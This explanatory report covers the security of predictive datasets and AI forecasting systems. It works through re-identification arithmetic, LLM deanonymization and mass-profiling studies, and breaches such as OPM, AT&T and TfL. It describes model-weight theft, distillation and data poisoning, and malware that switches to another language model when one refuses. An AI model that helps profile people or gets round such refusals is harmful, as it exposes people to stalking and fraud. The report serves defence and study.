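# Securing predictive datasets and forecasting systems against theft and misuse

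## What predictive datasets and forecasting systems are, and who would want to steal them

A predictive dataset is a collection of records that is valuable mainly because it lets the holder predict something the records do not contain. For example, each row in a table of train journeys holds little more than a card number, a stop and a time, but the whole table gives a good idea of where a particular card will be used at 8:30 next Tuesday morning. Phone-location logs, card payments and search histories have the same property. Their owners usually collect them for another purpose, such as billing, and may never think of them as predictive.

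A forecasting system is an AI system built or adapted to give probabilities for future events, such as elections, wars or price moves. Most recent ones put a large language model (a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text) inside a second program, the scaffold, which directs its research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system can look up evidence, call other tools and revise its estimate over several steps before giving a final probability. The paper reports that systems that retrieve evidence and reason over it have come close to the accuracy of human forecasters on selected sets of questions, which makes them worth stealing too.

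Personal prediction concerns the behaviour, traits or whereabouts of a particular person or group: that the holder of card 4417, say, will get off at the hospital stop on Thursday morning. Event forecasting concerns the world at large, and an example from the same city would be a 70 percent probability that transit workers will strike before 1 March. An event question needs careful wording. Xu and colleagues require a resolution rule, which settles what counts as the event, and a resolution date, by which the answer is in. The forecaster then reports

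$$\hat{\pi} = \hat{P}(Z = 1 \mid I_t), \qquad t < \tau$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the strike happens and 0 if it does not, $I_t$ is the information available strictly before the moment $t$ of the forecast, and $\tau$ is the resolution date. Once that date arrives, anyone can score the forecast. The common Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so the 70 percent forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the workers strike and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if they don't, lower being better. From a long run of such scores a buyer can work out what a system is worth, and so can a thief.

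Personal prediction and event forecasting overlap. Whether a named minister resigns by June is a question about both a person and the world, and the formula would fit a rider's next stop as well as it fits a strike, though Xu and colleagues leave the prediction of movements out of their survey. For security, the difference is in what each kind needs. Personal prediction depends on private records, since it is hard to say much about card 4417 without that card's rows. Event forecasting draws heavily on news, company filings and other public material, and the scarce part is the system that turns it into good probabilities. Someone who wants personal predictions will therefore go for the data first, while someone who wants event forecasts will go for the system or just an account on it.

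### An invented transit agency

Suppose that a city transit agency, an invented one, has kept two years of trips for 10 million riders, each of whom makes two trips a day. That comes to

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times 730 = 14.6 \text{ billion records.}$$

At 100 bytes a record, enough for a card number, stop, vehicle, time and card type, the whole collection takes up about 1.46 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Each rider accounts for 1,460 records.

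A dataset similar to the invented one has been made public. In 2018 the government of the Australian state of Victoria gave a data-science competition the travel records of Myki, its public-transport smartcard. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, counted 15,184,336 cards and nearly 2 billion touch-on and touch-off events over three years, or roughly 130 events a card. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) puts the events at 1.8 billion. The average is probably low partly because people lost and replaced cards, since the release held more than twice as many cards as Victoria had residents. The release also left out intercity trains and some buses. The invented dataset has much more detail about each person, but Culnane and colleagues warned that even the Myki data could let an ex-partner or a one-time acquaintance work out where someone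 lives and works and when they travel.

The agency now trains a model on its trips. A model is a program that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the process that sets those numbers. Here the training program gives the model a card number and that card's trips up to some point, compares the model's prediction of the next stop with the stop the rider actually used, and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction slightly closer. After a very large number of repetitions, the model predicts fairly well where a rider will go next. This is personal prediction, so the model is not a forecasting system in the sense above. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, separates the weights from the architecture, the layout through which the data flows. Two developers can download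 the same architecture, train it on different data and end up with models that behave quite differently, because what a model learns is stored in its weights.

The agency's model has 1 billion weights at two bytes each, so it takes up 2 gigabytes, 1/730 the size of the trip data. That averages 200 bytes for each of the 10 million riders, the size of two trip records. The model can't hold every rider's full history, though it may hold some riders' histories in more detail than the average suggests. But 200 bytes is enough for a rider's home stop, work stop and usual hours, which is most of what a stalker would want to know. So it makes sense for the transit agency to follow the general advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, to treat an AI system's output as being as sensitive as its input data.

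A query service lets people send questions to a model that stays on its owner's computers. Programmers usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers. A planner at the agency might ask where riders of a closed station are likely to go instead, and would get an answer without access to the model's weights or the trip data.

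### The trips, the model and the use of the service

An attacker can steal the 1.46 terabytes of trip data or the 2-gigabyte model, or use the query service without permission. These losses differ mostly in whether the agency can end them.

Losing the trip records is the worst case. Whoever has them can run any query on them, including ones the agency would never have allowed, and can train a new model without time pressure. The agency can't get the records back. In Melbourne, anyone with the link could download the Myki data, and more than 190 teams worked with it during a two-month competition. As Culnane and colleagues point out, getting a new card would not protect anybody, because the copies still contain their old trips up to the middle of 2018. Such data becomes less useful for prediction as people move house and change jobs, but it still shows where they went.

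In 2024, attackers broke into the network of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport operator. About eighteen months later, the BBC put the number of people affected at around 10 million, according to The Star's *Millions had data stolen in 2024 London transport hack* (2026), after reviewing data from an anonymous source who had obtained a copy of the full database.

A stolen model is a narrower loss, but almost as permanent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a thief who has the weights can use the model's capability without further research. Any limits that the agency built into the service, such as refusing to answer questions about single cards, run on the agency's server and don't apply to the copy. RAND, the US research organisation that published the paper, had warned in 2024 that theft of the weights gives an attacker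 a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief doesn't get the agency's next month of trips, so the copy's predictions go out of date. This matters more for an event-forecasting system, because much of its skill comes from fetching and weighing the day's news, and a thief who has only the weights must also rebuild the software that does this.

Unauthorized use of a forecasting service is the one loss that an owner can stop. An intruder with a planner's password can query the system until the agency notices and cancels the account, and an adequate log will show which answers the intruder received. The agency cannot recover those answers, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. Commercial forecasting services are harder to protect because a hostile user may sign up and pay.

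Attackers can also do damage without taking anything. Vassilev's list of attackers' goals, presented for NIST, the US standards agency, includes knocking a model offline and making it give wrong output, as well as learning about a model's training data or parameters and misusing a system by getting round its owner's restrictions. A saboteur who secretly changed the transit agency's trip records would change what the model learned from them, and might not need to copy any of the records.

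### Attackers, their aims and their means

Sherman takes from US intelligence practice the idea that a threat consists of an adversary's intentions and capabilities. An agency that considers only one will misjudge the danger. A transit agency, for example, is not threatened by a spy service with no interest in bus passengers or by an angry customer who can't code. The most convenient measure of capabilities is RAND's scale of "operational capacity", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse. RAND pairs it with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the same-numbered level of operational capacity.

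| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to 1,000 dollars | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to 10,000 dollars | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to 1 million dollars | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but start with access |
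| OC4 | 100 people, a year | Up to 10 million dollars | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to 1 billion dollars | The top-priority operations of the strongest states |

Most data thieves want money. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the US telecoms company's yearly count of security incidents, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security company's digest of the same data, reports a financial motive in 88 percent of cases and espionage in 13 percent. The espionage share is probably too low, because the count includes only breaches that somebody noticed, and spies try harder than extortionists to go unnoticed. The count also covers every sort of data, most of which has no predictive value.

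The attack on TfL is the nearest real case to the invented agency. Two leading members of the criminal collective Scattered Spider carried it out, and in July 2026, when they were 20 and 18, a court sentenced each of them to five and a half years. According to the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), they infiltrated the network between 31 August and 3 September 2024. The intrusion exposed data from the refunds system for Oyster, London's travel card, left 148 systems inoperable and cost TfL a reported £29 million. An FBI official quoted by the NCA said the group relies on data extortion, in which criminals threaten to publish stolen data unless the victim pays. Such criminals can profit without predicting anything, either by extorting the victim or by selling the names to scammers. Any prediction is done later by whoever ends up with a copy of the data.

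Insiders have less money than the syndicates but more access. At the transit agency, the obvious candidate is an analyst who can already query all 14.6 billion records and who is angry, in debt, or about to join a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders at OC3 with the syndicates because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Positive Technologies attributes 12 percent of cases to insiders, a figure that includes both deliberate acts and mistakes. Sherman also counts unwitting insiders among the threats, such as an employee who falls for a phishing email.

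Commercial rivals want to avoid the cost of collecting data and training models. A ride-hailing company would want to know which of the agency's routes run full at midnight, but would have little interest in who is on board. Rivals have a stronger motive to steal forecasting systems, because a forecast of a price move loses most of its value once several traders have it. Sherman describes a hypothetical startup with no revenue yet, whose executives believe that a competitor with a copy of their model's weights could beat them to market and put them out of business.

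States have the widest aims. The Myki release marked each card with one of 74 types, openly labelling 371 federal police passes and 424 passes for state parliamentarians. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* also lists asylum seekers among the card types, which would be useful to the governments they fled. A state would want a forecasting system for early warning of other countries' moves, or for a second opinion on its own plans. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes one such system, names geopolitical forecasting as a sensitive use and recommends human oversight. Few targets ever attract an OC5 operation, but RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and the travel records of 10 million people could plausibly justify one.

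RAND's scale measures the effort of breaking in, so it is of little use for assessing people who get the data afterwards. An abusive ex-partner could not realistically break into a transit agency's database, but doesn't need to once a copy is circulating. Culnane and colleagues identified an acquaintance's card using one tram ride that one of them had shared with him and a rough idea of where he lived.

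## How combined records make people predictable

The invented transit agency's 1,460 trip records for card 4417 reveal the rider's home, job and standing appointment, and the weeks when the rider was out of town. Aggregation means combining records like these, which reveal little individually, into a collection that reveals much more.

EU law doesn't treat anonymous data as personal data, so the definition of anonymous matters. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) lists the three tests that European privacy regulators apply: singling out, linkability and inference. Singling out means isolating one person's records, linkability means being able to connect records about the same person in different places, and inference means deducing something that nobody recorded. Prediction goes further by extending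 the pattern in those records into the future.

Culnane and colleagues used public tweets to find one person's travel card in the Myki release from Melbourne. The tweets came from Anthony Carbines, a member of the state parliament who often wrote about his train journeys and who agreed to serve as a case study. The researchers linked his tweets to the touch-on records by time and station. Only two cards of the parliamentary type had ever been used at the station near his office, and one of those had been used there only once. The other matched all 18 tweets the researchers checked. Three of the tweets would have been enough without the card type, because no other card of any type matched all three. The researchers could then look up every other journey on the card, including those he had never mentioned.

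Inference and prediction then need no further outside help. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite earlier research that used location data to infer people's income, friends, sleeping hours and workplaces. Simple counting can give useful predictions without a trained model. If card 4417 went to the hospital stop on 40 of the last 52 Thursdays, a fair first guess is that it has a 77 percent chance (40/52) of going there next Thursday.

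Linking works between datasets that seem unrelated. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, a paper on phone-location records, describes how researchers identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings by comparing it with reviews on the film site IMDb. It also describes a release of New York taxi trip data. Paparazzi photographs often show a cab's number, so anyone could combine them with the trip data to track celebrity passengers.

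### How many observations it takes

The usual way to measure how much an observation narrows the search is in bits. One bit halves the number of people who could be the target, two bits quarter it, and so on. Picking one rider out of 10 million therefore takes

$$\log_2(10{,}000{,}000) \approx 23.25 \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose that someone knows four things about a rider's travel, and that each is true of one rider in 64. Each is then worth 6 bits, because $2^6 = 64$. If the observations are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the odds of another, they add up to 24 bits, which is just enough. The number of riders who fit falls like this:

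$$10{,}000{,}000 \to 156{,}250 \to 2{,}441 \to 38 \to 0.6$$

The last figure is the expected number of other riders who would fit all four observations by chance. At 0.6, the attacker has only about a 55 percent chance ($e^{-0.6}$) that nobody else fits. Four observations are enough on average, but a careful attacker would want a fifth of the same kind, which cuts the expected number of false matches to 0.009 and raises the chance of a unique match to 99 percent.

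Observations of a person are not independent, because people repeat their routines. Suppose an acquaintance has seen the rider board at the same stop at about eight o'clock on four mornings running. The first sighting leaves 156,250 candidates. But if each of those people makes the same trip on a random half of all mornings, each later sighting adds only one bit, and the total is $6+1+1+1 = 9$ bits. That leaves about 19,500 riders. Seeing the rider on one weekday commute, a Saturday night trip across the river and a trip to the dentist would narrow the candidates far more. Farzanehfar and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated travellers. The simulation made people look more unique than they are if it picked each person's places evenly from the whole map, or spread their activity evenly over the day.

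Many real observations, however, carry much more than 6 bits. When Culnane and colleagues searched 15.2 million Myki cards for one of Rubinstein's own touch-on times, precise to the second, they got 48 matches. That reduction is worth about 18 bits, even though the touch-on was in the morning or evening rush and the search didn't use the station. Adding a second timestamp left only his card.

### What the phone and card studies found

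*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known measurement, which used 15 months of location records for 1.5 million phone users. The records gave the hour and the area covered by the nearest antenna. The researchers picked a few points at random from the data and counted how many other people shared them (Live Science, *Think You're Anonymous?*). Four points singled out 95 percent of users.

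Blurring the data reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so records ten times coarser would keep about 79 percent of the original uniqueness ($10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$). Blurring worked somewhat better on the Myki data. In one week of touch-ons, a single event with its exact time and place was unique for almost 80 percent of cards. With times cut to the hour, four events singled out just over 60 percent, and with only the date, three events singled out almost 30 percent. These shares rise if an attacker has a year of data, because there are many more events to choose from.

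Farzanehfar and colleagues' model estimates that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a population of 60 million. That is an extrapolation, and the lower bound they could prove is only 22 percent, though it rises to 87 percent with a fifth point. Even 22 percent is well above the 5 percent that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. The researcher El Emam had reasonably objected that 1.5 million people is a small group and that in a whole country everybody has a double. El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of some 20 million, using a method that assumes everyone who isn't unique has exactly one identical twin in the data. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this method on three months of records for a million people. Given the figures for 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30 percent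 of the full million, when the true share was about 70 percent.

The share also varies with the place and the kind of record. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found a share of about 75 percent for phone users in Shenzhen, China, again with four points, and no more than about 80 percent with further points. Shenzhen's users may have made fewer calls. For credit cards, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues found a share of 90 percent in *Unique in the shopping mall*, which used three months of purchases by 1.1 million people. Knowing the price of a purchase made people easier to identify.

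These figures give the share of people who could be identified by someone who already knows where they were at four moments. An ex-partner or a colleague easily knows that much. A stranger would first have to find out where they had been, and their addresses are often enough. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a review of research on phone records, cites a finding that up to 35 percent of a network's users could be identified from the two phone towers they use most, probably those for home and work, if their addresses were available.

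### Language models and ordinary text

All of this matching relied on data arranged in columns. Most of what people leave behind online is prose, which until recently a person had to read. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models can read it instead.

Researchers tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A model removed names, handles and links, and the agent was given a description of each user. It correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent. It gave a wrong name for 25 and made no guess for nearly all the others, so about nine in ten of its guesses were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars. The researchers also ran the agent on 33 interviews with scientists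 that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. They judged that it correctly named nine of the scientists, though they say nobody can fully verify this.

To see how the matching works, the team also built a version without web search. Its task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model first summarised what each account revealed about its owner. A search program then turned the summaries into lists of numbers and picked the 100 most similar accounts for each profile. Stronger models compared these candidates and gave a confidence score, and the system made a guess only when the score reached a chosen threshold. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of guesses were right, the system identified 45 percent of the owners. The older method used on the Netflix ratings, adapted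 to job titles and cities, identified 0.1 percent.

Another test, on the discussion site Reddit, shows that people become easier to match across records as the records share more details. The researchers split each user's posts about films in half and tried to match the halves up again. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3 percent of the users whose halves had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more.

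Lermen and colleagues think their success rates are probably higher than a real attacker's would be, because people who link their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The LinkedIn test also always included the right account among the candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 only reduced the share of accounts found from 68 to 55 percent, with nine in ten guesses correct in both cases.

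### What an agent can find out about a named person

In December 2026 an overlapping team turned to people whose names are known. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. The agent starts from a name and enough detail to tell the person from namesakes. Its sources include social networks, public registers and commercial databases, among them services that search past leaks, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for a Russian security site.

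The team ran the agent on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and their median estimate of the time a person would have needed to do the same work was 30 hours. They found a median of 11 surprising items each, and 27 percent thought the contents could do serious harm.

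For a direct comparison, the team hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. According to 凤凰网's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, the comparison used 88 preset questions about seven of the volunteers.

| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
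| AI agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could, even though they were allowed their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov notes that the comparison is still somewhat unfair to the investigators, because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. Seven people is also a small sample, but the cost gap of almost 18 to 1 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

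The agent did well largely because it combined small pieces of information. It guessed hidden web addresses by trying many possibilities, and it inferred time zones from the timestamps on programmers' saved code changes. It reconstructed when one volunteer's relationships had begun and ended and found that two overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they had thought was well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that their home address was nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have inferred it.

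The dossiers also contained mistakes. Almost 97 percent of the volunteers found at least one, though a close check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3 percent of statements were false. These figures are consistent because, if errors fell at random, a dossier with 115 statements would contain at least one about 97 percent of the time, and a text of 12,800 words can easily hold that many statements. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could end a career. Readers who check several statements and find them true will tend to believe the false ones too.

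The researchers tested whether people could protect themselves by planting false information. One volunteer changed a birth year and a home town on social media and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent noticed that the volunteer was deliberately falsifying the record. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent use about 5 percent more of its budget.

The paper argues that cost used to protect most people, since hardly anyone was worth 30 hours of an investigator's time. At $100 each, dossiers on all 10 million riders in the invented city would still cost $1 billion, the upper budget limit for RAND's highest attacker level. Dossiers on 1,000 of them would cost $100,000, which a criminal syndicate could afford, and choosing the 1,000 would cost less.

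### What a prediction is worth to a criminal

Suppose that 1 percent of people would fall for a fake message about a transit refund, that each contact costs $1 and that a success brings in $50. Sending the message to people at random loses money:

$$0.01 \times \$50 - \$1 = -\$0.50 \text{ per contact.}$$

Now the criminal gets hold of a model that ranks people by how likely they are to fall for it. In its top group, 10 percent would:

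$$0.10 \times \$50 - \$1 = \$4.00 \text{ per contact.}$$

Over 100,000 contacts, using the model to choose targets turns a $50,000 loss into a $400,000 gain. The fraud is profitable even though nine of every ten people the model picks don't fall for it, because it breaks even when 2 percent do.

Language models also make contacting people cheaper. If each message cost 10 cents, a criminal could write to people at random, without any prediction, and earn 40 cents a contact. The ranked list would still be worth $4.50 more per contact. Prediction therefore matters most for frauds that need a phone call, a forged document or a person's time.

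A good profile can also raise the success rate. Researchers at Harvard tested a tool that collected online information about each participant and used it to write a tailored phishing email. *Un nuevo malware no solo roba tus contraseñas*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that 54 percent clicked the link, compared with 12 percent for a generic message. Clicking a link is still well short of losing money, and a full dossier would be far too expensive for a $50 fraud. If a dossier costs $100, each contact costs $1 and 10 percent of attempts succeed, the criminal needs more than $1,000 from each victim to break even.

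Criminals have begun to sell this kind of sorting. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy the passwords, cookies and other personal data on a computer, and the data from one machine is called a log. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* describes a shop that the security company Hudson Rock discovered. Each log there comes with a short text on who seems to own the computer, where they work and which accounts are worth buying. Buyers can type in requests such as "citrix access to healthcare provider". One listing offered a log from a reception computer at a Canadian eye clinic, with 11 saved passwords, for $10. Another, for $9, came from the household of a defence contractor and had a score of 100 out of 100.

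Much of what the shop advertises is unproven. Its operator says it holds tens of millions of logs and more than a billion accounts, at prices from 25 cents. Hudson Rock matched several of the logs to its own records, and some came from computers infected less than a day earlier, so at least part of the stock is real and fresh. Hudson Rock has not verified the total, the fresh share or any completed sale. The shop also does not explain how it calculates its scores, so a buyer who pays $9 for a perfect score may be getting a guess.

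A program called VOLTA-AUTODOXER builds the same step into the malware. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos security researchers discovered it. After the usual theft, the program uses the victim's open sessions to search their email for receipts that confirm a home address and to collect their food-delivery orders. It sends all of this to a commercial language model, with instructions to rank the victim's valuables by how easily they could be turned into money. If the model refuses, the program tries two others. The Indian Express's *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* adds that it is unclear whether anyone has used the program yet.

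### The limits of personal prediction

A fraudster needs only a weak model, and only weak models exist for many of the things people most want to predict. The classic demonstration is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5 percent in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

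That was before language models became good, so it would be rash to treat 20 percent as a ceiling. A newer example comes from medicine, where records are long and fairly standard. In 2025, Shmatko and colleagues published Delphi-2M, a model built like a language model but trained on the disease histories of about 400,000 people in Britain to predict more than 1,000 diseases. One common measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher risk to a person who later gets a disease than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Delphi-2M averaged about 76 percent on British data and about 67 percent on Danish records that it had not been trained on, and it was less accurate for predictions further into the future. An insurer with 100,000 customers could make money from such predictions, but they are not much use for telling one person what they will die of.

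Zufferey and colleagues at ETH Zurich in Switzerland collected about 62,000 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users, who also took a standard personality test. According to GeekWeek's Polish report *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, a model adapted to predict personality from this material was right between 35 and 61.8 percent of the time, depending on the kind of data. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how often guessing would be right. If the test sorted people into three equal groups, guessing would be right a third of the time, and 35 percent would be barely better. GeekWeek lists emotional stability and agreeableness as the easiest traits to predict, while Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios* (2026) lists neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) and extraversion. Both report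 that longer chat histories gave better predictions.

Movement is much easier to predict, because people keep returning to the same places. In the phone data that Farzanehfar and colleagues used, the ten places a person visited most accounted for more than 85 percent of their activity. Knowing those ten places doesn't reveal which one the person will be at on a given morning, but it leaves few likely options, and the time of day narrows them further. The transit model would predict evictions poorly, but it would probably predict quite well who will be on the 8:30 train, and a stalker could find someone with that prediction alone.

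### Classifying a compilation

Governments have long had to deal with aggregation in their own files. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the items don't reveal individually.

The 371 federal police passes in the Myki data are a useful example if we imagine an American agency holding them. A single touch-on by one of those cards at a suburban station would reveal little. Three years of touch-ons by all of them could show when shifts change and which unmarked building a dozen officers keep visiting. No single row shows these patterns, so the table would plausibly meet both conditions even though every row stayed unclassified.

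The rule is hard to apply because the order sets no number of rows at which a harmless extract becomes a secret one. Somebody has to decide, and an employee who copies a few rows a day may never cross the line on any single day. The rule also invites overuse, because it is hard to prove that a document could not be one of the pieces an enemy needs. The legal scholar David Pozen warned in 2005 that this reasoning is easy to abuse, writing about the government's habit of withholding harmless documents because an enemy might piece them together.

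The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It would not apply to a company that compiled the same officers' movements from phone apps, or to anyone who ran an agent like the one Paleka and colleagues built on the officers' names.

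## How large datasets are stolen or bought

In 2014 and 2015, intruders copied sensitive but unclassified records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal staffing and at that time also ran most background checks for security clearances. Applicants filled in a 127-page form about their relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and mental health. The intruders took investigation records on 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million spouses, partners and others who had not applied for anything. They also took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

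A 2016 staff report by the House oversight committee describes how intruders stole records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In March 2014, a government computer-emergency team warned OPM that somebody was copying material from its network. OPM watched this intruder for two months and then shut them out. By then, a second intruder had logged in with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks for OPM, and had installed a hidden way back in, which OPM's clean-up missed. The second intruder copied the investigation files in July and August 2014, the personnel files in December and the fingerprints the following March. OPM did not discover this intrusion until April 2015, eleven months after it began. OPM had been slow to require a second proof of identity at login, which would have made the contractor's password useless on its own.

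American officials blamed China for the theft of OPM's files, but China denies that its government was involved. No public evidence shows anyone using the files against a particular person, and no wave of fraud followed, so the thief was probably not after money. The clearest reported effect was on the CIA, which withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, according to the Washington Post. The CIA does its own background checks, so a spy service could compare OPM's files with the list of embassy staff and suspect anyone missing from the files of working for the CIA.

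An opinion article in The Cipher Brief groups the theft of the OPM files with the thefts of nearly 80 million people's records from the health insurer Anthem and some 145 million people's financial histories from the credit agency Equifax. Someone with all three datasets could look up who holds a clearance, who is in debt and who might give way under pressure. The article, written by people who work on secure communications systems, cites no case in which anybody has done this. But US prosecutors have charged Chinese nationals over the Anthem theft and members of the Chinese military over the Equifax theft, so it is plausible that one government has all three.

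### AT&T's call records

In April 2024, somebody copied the call and text records of nearly all mobile customers of AT&T, an American phone company. AT&T had stored the records on Snowflake, a platform where businesses store and search very large tables. According to the notice AT&T filed with the US financial regulator that July, the records covered six months of 2022 and one day in January 2023. They included the numbers each customer had been in contact with, how often, and the total length of the calls. Some also included the number of an antenna, which indicates a rough location. The records contained no names, but AT&T said that public online tools can often match a name to a phone number.

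US prosecutors later accused two men of taking about 50 billion call and text records from a company whose description fits AT&T. That averages around 460 records for each of some 109 million accounts, roughly a third of what the invented transit agency has on each rider. This is enough to make predictions. For example, if a customer calls a divorce lawyer and then three letting agents, anyone reading the records can guess that the customer is about to move house.

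Mandiant, the security company that investigated the Snowflake thefts, found that the intruders had logged in with customers' real passwords, so they needed no flaw in Snowflake's own software. Infostealer malware had copied the passwords from infected computers, in some cases as early as 2020. Many of the passwords had not been changed for years, and the accounts had no second login step. Mandiant and Snowflake told roughly 165 organisations that they might have been exposed.

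The copying of AT&T's logs began on 14 April. The company found out on 19 April, when a hacker claimed to have them, but by its own dates the copying continued until 25 April. WIRED reported that AT&T paid the thief about $370,000 to delete the data and received a video as proof, though a video can't show that no other copy exists.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026, an account calling itself FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram of what it said were more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data. According to Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, experts believe the data came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a state-run centre that does heavy computing for more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The samples included documents marked "secret" in Chinese and renderings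 of bombs and missiles. Most of this is research material rather than a predictive dataset like the transit records, but the case shows how much data a thief may be able to take.

The only account of the method comes from the alleged thief, who described it to the security researcher Marc Hofer. The thief claimed to have entered through a compromised VPN domain (a VPN gives outside users an encrypted connection to a network) and copied the data over about six months with a network of automated programs. CNN could not verify this account or the origin of the data, though the experts it consulted thought the samples looked genuine. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne did not find the technique remarkable. The data apparently went to many servers at once, in small flows that are less noticeable than one large one.

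If the claim is true, the centre was losing data at an average rate of

$$\frac{10^{16} \text{ bytes}}{182 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}} \approx 636 \text{ megabytes a second,}$$

or 55 terabytes a day. At that rate, the transit agency's 1.46 terabytes would be gone in 38 minutes. It is hard to believe that nobody would notice such a flow for half a year, although a centre whose clients routinely move huge simulation files is a better place to hide it than most. The samples are good evidence that somebody got in, but much weaker evidence for the 10 petabytes.

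The sellers asked thousands of dollars for a limited preview and hundreds of thousands for everything, payable in cryptocurrency. The full price works out at $10 to $100 a terabyte, so the disks to store the data could cost as much as the data itself. Hofer thinks probably only state intelligence services could work through so much material. Cary adds that some interested governments may already have it. It is not publicly known whether anyone bought it.

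### AI-assisted break-ins at US agencies

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaking into several government networks with an AI hacking tool called Artex. Officials saw early signs pointing to China in November and have since become more confident (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as disinformation (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). The Times did not name the officials and said it was unclear how significant the breaches were.

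One of the systems serves the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts use it to study open sources, including news, social media and satellite pictures. These sources also include data from private brokers, according to *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026). The contents are mostly public or for sale, but the analysts' own activity is sensitive. An intruder who can see their searches learns what US intelligence cares about and what it is missing, according to a security adviser in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026). The search log would also be a predictive dataset, since a sudden run of searches about one port might precede an operation there. The break-in happened several weeks before it became public, according to *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track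 Social Media* (IBTimes UK). The agencies have not disclosed how the intruders got in or whether they copied anything.

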